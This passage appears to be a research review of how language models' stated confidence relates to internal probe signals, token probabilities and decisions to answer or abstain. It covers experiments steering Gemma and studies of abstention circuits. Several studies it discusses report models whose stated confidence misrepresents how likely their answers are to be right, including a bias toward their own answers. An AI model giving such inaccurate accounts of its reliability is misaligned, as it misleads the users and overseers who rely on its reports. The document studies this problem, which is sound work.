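For wrong answers that Gemma changed, another probe predicted whether the new answer would be right. Its AUROC was only 0.614, but stated confidence and token probabilities predicted this no better than chance.

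*Inside-Out* (2025) compared probes with outputs, including P(True), from three models on four kinds of fact. The probe was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in all twelve combinations. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the amount of unexpressed information seems to vary a lot between models.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* claims that accuracy and stated confidence correspond to separate directions in the activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model answered correctly, with a correlation of 0.80, and another predicted the model's stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

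That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated readings if the activations are correlated. The probes also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence score.

On maths problems, steering along the confidence direction moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% to as high as 86% and as low as 18%, so the direction affects what the model states. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the accuracy probe found.

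### Planted errors

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in arithmetic problems to see whether models would report them. They wrote 500 problems with two to four steps and made 1,400 versions, 900 of which contained a wrong intermediate result presented as the model's own earlier reply. For example, some results were too high by one, and some came from adding instead of multiplying. They tested four small models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

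A linear probe distinguished prompts with a planted error from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.985 for every model. No measure based on token probabilities did better than 0.694. The models without extended reasoning never hedged. When the researchers required a confidence score, the scores took only two values, and answers with the high score were wrong about as often as answers with the low one.

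The probe detected a wrong number in the prompt, which is different from predicting a wrong final answer, so this is weaker evidence of unreported doubt than it appears. Among problems with a planted error, the probe's AUROC for predicting which errors would make the final answer wrong was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. There is therefore no reason to expect a model's confidence in its final answer to track the probe's output.

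Much of what the probe detected may also have been visible in the text. When Goel and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, a probe reached about 0.91 on the raw token representations, before any layer had processed them. In another test, when they had the model redo the faulty step, the share of problems that the probe flagged fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise to match. They claim only that the probe can decode the error from the activations, and leave open whether it affects the model's answer.

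### Components that raise the stated number

Stated confidence might also leave out doubt because parts of the network push the score up. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in two models with about 3 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they asked the model for a confidence score twice, once after its own answer and once after replacing that answer with the correct one. They selected cases where the swap sharply lowered confidence, then traced which connections accounted for the difference.

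The measure of confidence was the average logit of high scores such as 90 minus the average logit of low scores such as 10. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing 3,000 of roughly 528,000 connections reduced this difference by at least 75%. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across datasets.

Steering ten components made stated confidence much better calibrated. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The improvement was smaller on academic multiple-choice questions, where Qwen's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188.

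Steering could improve calibration without revealing hidden doubt. Lowering every confidence score would make an overconfident model better calibrated, even if the new scores were no better at identifying wrong answers. With moderate steering, Llama had an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. Stronger steering lowered the ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. Lower is better for both, but the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger steering probably made the confidence scores less informative. Rescaling the stated scores against an answer key gave an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network.

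A control experiment suggests that these components don't respond to whether an answer is true. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's answers, such as "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation, with four alternatives and measured the average fall in the preference for high scores.

| Replacement | Example | Fall in preference for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | 8.50 |
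| Correct answer in other words | political leader | 8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | 8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered confidence about as much as replacing it with nonsense. In these cases, the overconfidence looks more like a bias toward the model's own answer than suppressed doubt. But Zhao and colleagues selected cases of confident error, so this doesn't rule out a more accurate confidence signal elsewhere in the network.

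### Does the doubt belong to the model or the probe?

The main objection to this evidence is that a probe for correctness learns from an answer key, which the model doesn't have. Suppose a model often gets questions about minor tennis players wrong. Its activations will reflect the topic, and a probe can learn from the answer key that this topic predicts errors. The probe would then predict mistakes well even if the network itself didn't link the topic to uncertainty. An operator could still use the probe to catch errors, but calling its output the model's unstated doubt would be misleading.

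Several comparisons suggest that this is a real problem. Kapoor and colleagues found that a classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings, numerical summaries that a separate model produces from text, did about as well as a frozen probe. They also found that Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for larger models. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B could. A stronger model may know more of the answers, so the researchers repeated the test with the answers hidden. They concluded that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

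Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on two reasoning models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often it backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was unlikely to be due to chance, but it fell short of the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that the probe used information in the activations.

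They also found that a probe's reading depends on how they trained it. They compared failed attempts that a single step had made unrecoverable with failed attempts that could still have succeeded. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one probe gave the unrecoverable attempt the higher score in 76% of pairs. Another probe, trained differently on the same layers, did so in only 40%.

A convincing probe should therefore clearly beat both a good text classifier and a probe trained on another model's activations, on topics outside its training data. That would show that the activations contain information specific to the model, but not that the model uses it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, for example, probes could read correctness even at tokens where steering had no effect on the stated confidence.

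Another approach is to train the probe on the model's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma's own verdicts as labels instead of an answer key. Other researchers train probes to predict whether a model will abstain.

The most direct test would be to change the activations along the direction a correctness probe uses, while keeping the question and answer the same. Changes of equal size in random directions would be the control. The steering experiments on stated confidence don't settle the question, because they used directions derived from differences in stated confidence. Experiments that steer whether a model abstains extend the same approach to decisions.

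If the stated confidence changed, the information the probe reads would already be contributing to it. If only the model's verdicts or decisions changed, that would be strong evidence of doubt that the model acts on but doesn't state. If nothing changed, the model probably wouldn't be using that information.

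## Does internal confidence cause a model to answer or abstain?

A probe can find signs of doubt in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use them. To show that confidence affects what a model does, researchers have to change the confidence and see whether the model's choices change too. Kumaran and colleagues tried this in a four-phase experiment, which is where the question about the Frank Rosenblatt Award comes from. They used 1,000 factual questions and four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

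In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of four answers, and the researchers recorded the rescaled token probability of the chosen answer. In Phase 2, they added abstaining as a fifth option. In Phase 3, they altered Gemma's activations, and in Phase 4 they told the models how confident to be before answering.

Confidence, measured by the Phase 1 probabilities, was used to predict the model's choices in Phases 2 and 4. Phase 2 added abstaining as a fifth option, which takes probability away from the other four, so confidence measured there would partly reflect the model's tendency to abstain.

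### When models choose freely

The Phase 2 prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer among the options. It told the model to choose option 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer, because it was "better to be safe than sorry". Gemma abstained on 27% of the questions, Qwen on 44%, GPT-4o on 57% and DeepSeek on 82%. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%.

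They then fitted each model's choices with the logistic curve introduced earlier, adding a term for question difficulty:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C·c + β_D·d)

Here c is the model's Phase 1 confidence, and d is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a higher d means an easier question. With this extra term, the implicit threshold becomes:

c* = −(β₀ + β_D·d) / β_C

For Gemma, β₀ is 2.692, β_C is −5.575 and β_D is −0.837, and the average d is 0.66. The threshold is therefore (2.692 − 0.552)/5.575, or 38.4%, although a figure caption in the paper gives 38.6%. The reported thresholds for the other models are 67.5% for Qwen, 74.2% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o.

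The chance of abstaining falls gradually as confidence passes these thresholds. At 56% confidence, well above its threshold, Gemma still has a 27% chance of abstaining. Its threshold also depends on question difficulty, ranging from 48% for questions GPT-4o never got right to 33% for those GPT-4o always got right. The estimate of GPT-4o's own threshold is less certain. It fits the coefficients of the regression with the most predictors, but the regression with confidence alone implies a threshold of 56%.

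Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than question difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, or ten numbers summarising the question's content. On pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one, confidence alone scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019, question content 0.017 and the Wikipedia match 0.005. With all the predictors in one regression, the standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any other. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with about 63% lower odds of abstaining.

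However, all the predictors together had a pseudo-R² of only 0.139, so much of the behaviour remains unexplained. The test of question content was also fairly weak, because the ten numbers kept just 23% of the variation in the original summaries.

Adding stated confidence to the other predictors raised GPT-4o's pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215, even though stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) later found that stated confidence predicts whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

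The researchers also trained a probe on Gemma's activations from Phase 1, just before it answered, to predict whether it would abstain in Phase 2. After they removed what both confidence measures could explain, the remaining signal still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. They don't know what this signal represents. It apparently isn't knowledge of whether the answer is right, because a separate probe for correctness added nothing to the two confidence measures (AUROC 0.51). But the correctness probe was weak even on its own (AUROC 0.59), so this is only modest evidence that Gemma doesn't act on hidden knowledge of its errors.

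Abstaining also made GPT-4o only slightly more reliable. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer. If it gave the same answers to the questions it answered in both phases, it had been right in Phase 1 on about 60% of the questions it later declined.

### Steering Gemma

The first two phases show only a correlation. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations while it answered questions with the Phase 2 prompt. To find a direction for steering, they took a separate set of questions and computed a margin for each:

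m = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

The experiment used 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. In the large-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the small-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The steering direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations.

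Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. With the strongest steering towards low confidence, 59.2% of its answers were correct. With the strongest steering towards high confidence, it answered nearly three times as many questions, and 53.7% of its answers were correct. These figures imply that about 51% of the extra answers were correct, so steering towards low confidence had suppressed many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

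The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect according to the intermediate variables it passes through. They considered two routes:

- **Confidence:** steering might shift probability between abstaining and the best answer. They measured this as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining.
- **Policy:** steering might make Gemma more or less willing to abstain at the same level of confidence. They measured this as the change in the fitted curve linking the best answer's probability to abstention.

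The total effect was −0.82 on the log-odds scale. The confidence route accounted for −0.55 (67.1%) and the policy route for −0.22 (26.2%), and the direct effect was −0.32. These parts add up to more than the total because the logistic curve is not a straight line, so the percentages are approximate. Controlling for question difficulty raised the confidence route's share to 71.0%.

### Did steering change the confidence or the choice?

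The steering direction may partly encode the choice between answering and abstaining. The two groups of questions differed both in how confident Gemma was in its answer and in how close it came to abstaining. Adding the direction could therefore make Gemma less likely to choose option 5 without raising its confidence in its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues built the direction this way because researchers usually derive a steering direction from the context in which they will apply it, and because only the Phase 2 prompt has Gemma use its confidence to decide whether to abstain. They also used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the contrast is not simply between answering and abstaining or between right and wrong answers. These choices help, but Gemma was still close to abstaining on the small-margin group.

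The mediation analysis doesn't remove this problem, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The "confidence" route is therefore the change in the margin between those two probabilities. Since that margin determines the choice, we should expect this route to explain most of the effect.

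Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining (option 5) has 0.25, which were Gemma's averages without steering. If steering only makes abstaining more attractive, raising its probability to 0.40, the four answers must share 0.60 instead of 0.75. The best answer then falls to about 0.30, and Gemma abstains. The best answer still has 49% of the four answers' combined probability, so Gemma's relative preference for it hasn't changed, but the analysis would count its fall as a loss of confidence in the answer.

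The same arithmetic may explain part of the −0.89 correlation between changes in the best answer's probability and changes in the probability of abstaining, which Kumaran and colleagues take as evidence of a coherent shift in confidence. Some negative correlation is inevitable because the probabilities of all the options have to add up to one. The best answer's share of the probability given to the four answers would be a better measure.

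A later experiment partly addresses the concern about the direction. Kumaran steered a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, along a direction for stated confidence, and the model's decisions to answer or abstain still shifted. This direction was derived from activations before any mention of abstaining, so it can't encode a response to the abstention prompt, but it could still encode a general readiness to commit to an answer.

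The prompt's wording raises a different doubt because it allowed for questions with no correct option. A model that picked option 5 might have been unsure which answer was right, or it might have been fairly sure that none of them was, in which case it was answering rather than abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues point out that every question did have a correct option and that difficulty and content predicted abstention poorly, but neither fact shows how the models understood option 5. Phase 4 used clearer wording, but the steering experiment used the Phase 2 prompt, so its results remain ambiguous.

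The experiment is good evidence that Gemma's activations contain a direction that controls abstention and is related to confidence, but weaker evidence that Gemma's choice changed because its belief about its answer changed.

### Following an instructed threshold

In Phase 4, the model was prompted to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right. It was to give the answer if that probability was above T%, and to choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, if it was below. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Abstaining now clearly meant deferring because of low confidence.

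Phase 1 confidence still predicted the choice to answer or abstain. For GPT-4o, adding it to a regression containing only the threshold raised pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. Confidence and the threshold had similar standardised effects (1.09 and 1.03).

To see how closely the models followed the instruction, the researchers calculated the instructed threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out difficulty, this is

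T* = shift + scale × confidence

A model that follows the instruction exactly has a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so T* equals its confidence. The softness values in the table measure, in percentage points, how gradually the model switches from answering to abstaining.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Softness | T* at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
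| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |

Gemma's scale of 0.66 means that a one-point rise in confidence offset only a two-thirds-point rise in the threshold. GPT-4o gave its confidence too much weight but leaned strongly toward abstaining overall. According to its fitted line, it would abstain more than half the time when its confidence was below 54%, even with an instructed threshold of 0%.

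DeepSeek looks closest to exact compliance, but its transition from answering to abstaining is the most gradual. At a threshold 39 points below T*, it still has a 27% chance of abstaining. The T* values in the table assume a difficulty score of zero, which describes a question GPT-4o never got right. For a question of average difficulty, the coefficients give a T* of about 62% for Gemma and 96% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek would be too willing to answer.

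Each 10-point increase in the threshold made GPT-4o's answers only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. At a threshold of 90%, at least about 90% of its answers would have been right if its confidence had been well calibrated and it had followed the instruction.

Gemma's compliance also clearly depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not an exception. Other experiments that vary the penalty for a wrong answer have found models that hardly respond to the change.

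Kumaran and colleagues conclude that telling a model what threshold to use changes its decision rule but leaves its underlying confidence largely unchanged. Their evidence is that Phase 1 confidence still predicts whether the model answers or abstains. But they measured that confidence before giving any threshold, so the instruction could not have affected it. The model's confidence might be different while it follows the instruction.

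### A circuit for committing and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were about unsolved problems, and others came with a passage that lacked the information needed to answer.

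They measured the model's preference just before it began its reply, using the logits of possible first tokens:

Δ = highest logit of a token that starts an answer − highest logit of a token that starts a deferral

A positive Δ means the model prefers answering to producing a deferral token such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown". The sign of Δ matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

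Δ is approximately the sum of contributions from the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. The researchers gave each of the most promising components an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure either to open every gate or to close every gate. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open.

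These two groups form the circuit, a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP sublayers. The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier. Even when a model eventually abstained, its preference for answering usually grew through the first 80% of the layers and then fell sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the later push towards abstaining is often too weak to overcome the earlier push towards answering.

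Removing the components gave a more confusing picture. The table shows the average share of all test questions on which the model's preference changed.

| Components removed | From abstaining to answering | From answering to abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

The first row fits the theory on average, but two models with very large changes account for much of the difference. In four of the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components caused more changes towards abstaining. In the second row, removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made models answer more, which is the opposite of what their name suggests.

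The way the researchers sorted the components may explain this. A gate stays open if its component contributes more to Δ on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whether those contributions are positive or negative. For example, a component that adds 0 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones counts as commitment-promoting, although its only effect is to make the model abstain when it should. Removing it would make the model answer more unanswerable questions. Removing the commitment-promoting group also lowered the AUROC of Δ by 0.17 on average, compared with only 0.03 for the other group, which fits this explanation.

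Strengthening the components had effects that better matched their names. Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting group reduced mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% of answerable questions. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting group reduced mistaken answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions. Extreme strengthening of the commitment-promoting group nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, but extreme strengthening of the abstention-promoting group still left many mistaken answers.

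The circuit could implement a threshold on confidence. Suppose some components contribute in proportion to the model's confidence c, while the rest contribute a constant, so that Δ = a + b·c. The model then answers when c is at least −a/b. With a = −2 and b = 4, the threshold is 0.5. If an instruction to be careful lowered a to −3, the threshold would rise to 0.75. The order of the contributions doesn't matter, because only their sum determines the choice. Kumaran and colleagues also present their two stages, forming confidence and then applying a threshold, as a description of what the model computes, not where it does so.

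But Nguyen and colleagues did not measure confidence in a particular answer, so they can't show that Δ depends on it. They also studied a different kind of doubt. In one example, a passage about a Scottish election said that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats, and the question asked, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B replied that Labour's had not. The model identified the relevant party and what happened to it, but accepted the question's false premise. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, favouring abstention, but the rest of the network brought Δ to +1.37. A threshold on confidence in the answer might not have prevented this mistake, because the model could have been quite sure that the passage was about Labour.

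## Does stated confidence report correctness or readiness to commit?

In the four-phase study, Kumaran and colleagues found that in all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention despite being a weaker guide to correctness than token probability. A stated confidence of 80%, which seems to mean an 80% chance of being right, may have more to do with how ready the model is to put the answer forward than with whether the answer is right. Kumaran tested this in a follow-up study in June 2026.

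### Rating an answer before deciding whether to give it

The experiment has three steps, each in a separate run:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either with one of ten phrases or with a number from 0 to 100.
3. It sees the question and its answer again, and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining.

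The model rates its answer before any prompt mentions abstaining, and the last step omits the rating. A link between the rating and the decision to abstain therefore can't come from the model matching its decision to a rating it can see.

Kumaran compares how well a confidence signal predicts the model's choice with how well it predicts the truth:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

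The first term measures how well the signal ranks answers the model later gives above those it withholds. These are the results for short factual questions with four options, using the ten phrases:

| Model | Signal | Correctness | Abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | stated | 0.560 | 0.786 | +0.23 |
| | token probability | 0.623 | 0.765 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | stated | 0.533 | 0.796 | +0.26 |
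| | token probability | 0.663 | 0.635 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | stated | 0.587 | 0.707 | +0.12 |
| | token probability | 0.742 | 0.845 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | stated | 0.557 | 0.653 | +0.10 |
| | token probability | 0.734 | 0.673 | −0.06 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence was barely better than chance at predicting whether an answer was right, but quite good at predicting whether the model would give the answer or abstain. The evidence from GPT-4o is less clear, because its token probability predicted abstention better than its stated confidence did. Stated confidence showed the larger gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness only because it predicted correctness so poorly.

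The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations involving models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. For token probability, the average gap over 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero.

Kumaran also repeated the test without warning the models that some questions had no correct option. GPT-4o then abstained on 35% of the factual questions, down from 72%. The gap was still larger for the ten phrases than for token probability in all eight combinations of non-reasoning model and dataset.

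### Why the gap alone proves little

A signal can have a large decision-truth gap even if it is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at four levels of confidence and commits to an answer whenever its confidence is at least 0.5.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | commit |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | commit |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | abstain |
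| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | abstain |

Confidence perfectly predicts whether the model abstains, so the AUROC for abstention is 1.00. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.75, because some unlikely answers are right and some likely ones are wrong. The gap is +0.25, larger than Kumaran's average, even though this model's confidence contains only information about correctness.

A gap of zero is just as hard to interpret. If the same model abstained at random on one of the five answers at confidence 0.8, two of the five at 0.6, three at 0.4 and four at 0.2, the AUROC for abstention would also be 0.75. The gap would disappear because the model used its confidence less consistently when deciding whether to abstain, even though that confidence predicted correctness no better than before. Token probability may have a small gap partly because it is only loosely related to whether the model abstains.

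### Removing what the two signals share

Kumaran therefore relies on a second test, which compares two accounts of stated confidence. In one, stated confidence is a noisy measure of the evidence that the answer is right. In the other, it combines that evidence with a component that affects whether the model commits but is unrelated to correctness.

To tell them apart, Kumaran uses token probability as a stand-in for the evidence. A linear regression predicts stated confidence from token probability:

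stated confidence = a + b × token probability + residual

The residual is the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain. If stated confidence is just evidence plus noise, the residual should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also reflects readiness to commit to an answer, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. Reversing the procedure gives the part of token probability that stated confidence doesn't explain.

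| What remains | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

These are medians over four non-reasoning models and two datasets, with confidence stated as a phrase. The first row matches the commitment account. The second row shows that the rest of token probability predicts abstention about as well as stated confidence does, so stated confidence has no special link to the decision to abstain. The two signals differ mainly in what they add about correctness.

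The models also varied widely around the medians. On the factual questions, removing token probability barely affected how well Gemma 4's phrases predicted abstention (AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.77). For GPT-4o's phrases, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so most of their predictive power came from information they share with token probability. GPT-4o's numerical ratings kept more of their predictive power, with AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.68.

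### A mistaken belief would look the same

The residual test can rule out noise that enters only when the model produces its rating, but not errors in the estimate of correctness that the model uses for both the rating and the decision.

In a variation on the 20-answer example, the confidence levels in the table are the token probabilities. The model's own estimate is 0.2 too high for half the answers at each level and 0.2 too low for the other half, for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how familiar a name looks. The model states this estimate and commits to the answer if the estimate is at least 0.5.

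Removing token probability from stated confidence leaves a residual that is just the error of plus or minus 0.2. The model always commits when token probability is 0.8 and always abstains when it is 0.2. In between, it commits if the error is upward and abstains if it is downward. Upward errors therefore make up three quarters of the commitments but only a quarter of the abstentions. The residual predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.75 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.50, the same pattern Kumaran found. But this model has no separate readiness to commit, and its stated confidence is simply its best estimate of being right, although a poor one.

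Kumaran partly allows for this by noting that a badly calibrated estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. But the paper also describes stated confidence as a reading of an internal "commit-readiness state", which is a stronger claim than the residual test can support. An experiment could separate the two possibilities by announcing a heavy penalty for wrong answers before asking for the rating. The penalty should lower readiness to commit without changing the belief about correctness.

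Some evidence suggests that the extra component might be a bias toward the model's own answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers to rate without telling them who had written each one. Stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it favoured the model's own wrong answers. This fits the bias Zhao and colleagues traced to a small set of components. However, to explain which answers a model later withholds, the bias would have to be stronger for some answers than for others, because a uniform bias would raise all of the model's ratings equally.

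### Worse than chance?

For some models, the residual of stated confidence predicted correctness worse than chance. On the factual questions, Gemma 4's residual had an AUROC of 0.41, so right answers tended to have lower residuals than wrong ones. Kumaran takes this as strong evidence against the noisy-reading account, because if the residual contained leftover evidence about correctness, its AUROC should be above 0.5.

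The reversal is probably an artifact of models giving many answers the same rating. Among answers with the same rating, residuals differ only because the regression subtracts b times the token probability, so answers with higher token probabilities get lower residuals. Token probability predicts correctness, so correct answers tend to get lower residuals, which pushes the residual's AUROC below 0.5.

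In an extreme example of this effect, Gemma 4 gave 98.6% of its numerical ratings as 100 on a set of harder academic questions, so the ratings contained almost no information. Token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79. The residual had an AUROC of 0.215, close to 1 minus the AUROC for token probability.

Another analysis better supports the claim that stated confidence adds little about correctness. Kumaran put both kinds of rating and token probability into one regression. On the factual questions, token probability alone accounted for 72% to 87% of what the regression could explain about correctness, and neither rating added more than 4.3%. But on the academic questions, the phrases added as much as 12.7%. The subtraction problem can't explain the abstention result, because it would make the residual worse at predicting abstention.

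### Is token probability a good stand-in for evidence?

The residual test works only if token probability captures most of the evidence behind an answer. Any evidence it misses stays in the residual, which may predict abstention for that reason. This is a common problem with statistical controls. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed that controlling for an imperfect measure can make another measure falsely appear to add information. The false positive rate was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures, and approached 100% in some cases.

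Leftover evidence should also help predict correctness, so Kumaran's near-chance result is somewhat reassuring. But a choice made by applying a threshold can be easier to predict than correctness, and tied ratings lower the correctness score, so a modest amount of leftover evidence could go unnoticed.

Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang scored the same answers in two contexts, changing only the preceding text. The average AUROC for correctness was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 under the prompt that had produced the answers. Rescaling the probabilities can't cause such a change, so the context must have altered how the answers ranked. Kumaran used the better of these two contexts, the prompt that produced the answers, but the comparison shows how imperfect a stand-in token probability can be. Even a good predictor of correctness may not be the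 evidence the model relied on. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that answer logits are only a heuristic score.

In reasoning models, the final answer's probability is largely unreliable as a measure of the model's uncertainty because the reasoning inflates it. In a small test in *The Cost of Reasoning*, one round of reasoning and answering pushed the next answer's probability close to 1.

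Kumaran tried to avoid this problem by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the model's current answer. But on two of the datasets, the average probability of the top option was already above 0.99 at that point. In four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset that had token probabilities, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did. Stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention after controlling for token probability and correctness, but a weak control would leave most of that power whether stated confidence reports correctness or readiness to commit. For reasoning models, the main evidence is therefore the decision-truth gap, which a threshold on an ordinary estimate of correctness could also produce.

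Agreement among repeated samples might be a better stand-in. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it distinguished more accurate from less accurate groups of answers about twice as well as stated confidence, but required roughly ten times as much computation. If stated confidence still predicted abstention after researchers controlled for this agreement, the case for a separate component in reasoning models would be much stronger.

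### What Gemma's activations predict

Kumaran also looked for readiness to commit inside Gemma 4, at the token just after the answer, where *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* had found a stored confidence signal in Gemma 3. One probe learned to predict whether the answer was right, and another whether the model would later abstain.

The abstention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet seen the abstention prompt. The correctness probe reached about 0.66. Token probability and both kinds of stated confidence together predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations held information about the later choice that these signals did not fully capture. The abstention probe's readings also fell into two distinct groups. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model withheld.

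This is good evidence that much of the decision is already settled just after the answer. It is weaker evidence that the decision has little to do with estimated correctness, because comparing 0.94 with 0.66 has the same weakness as the decision-truth gap. The model makes the same choice every time it gets the same prompt, so its activations could in principle predict that choice perfectly, but they can predict correctness only as well as the model's knowledge allows.

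Kumaran argues that the signal arises largely after the model has committed to an answer. Probes on the last token of the question did much worse than later probes, at 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. But at that token the model had not yet read the options or chosen an answer, so some of the later improvement could come from reading the options. A probe placed just after the options would show how much.

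The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. As with the earlier probes for accuracy and stated confidence, this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Such similarities can also change with the task. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a similarity of up to +0.26 when Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

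### Steering with the shared part removed

The steering experiment tests whether the part of the activations specific to stated confidence can change the decision. Kumaran took the difference in average activations between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, then did the same for token probability. The two directions partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. Subtracting the overlap left a direction specific to stated confidence:

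v = v(stated) − (v(stated) · u) u

Here u is the token-probability direction, scaled to length 1. Kumaran added v to the activations at the end of the abstention prompt for 200 other questions.

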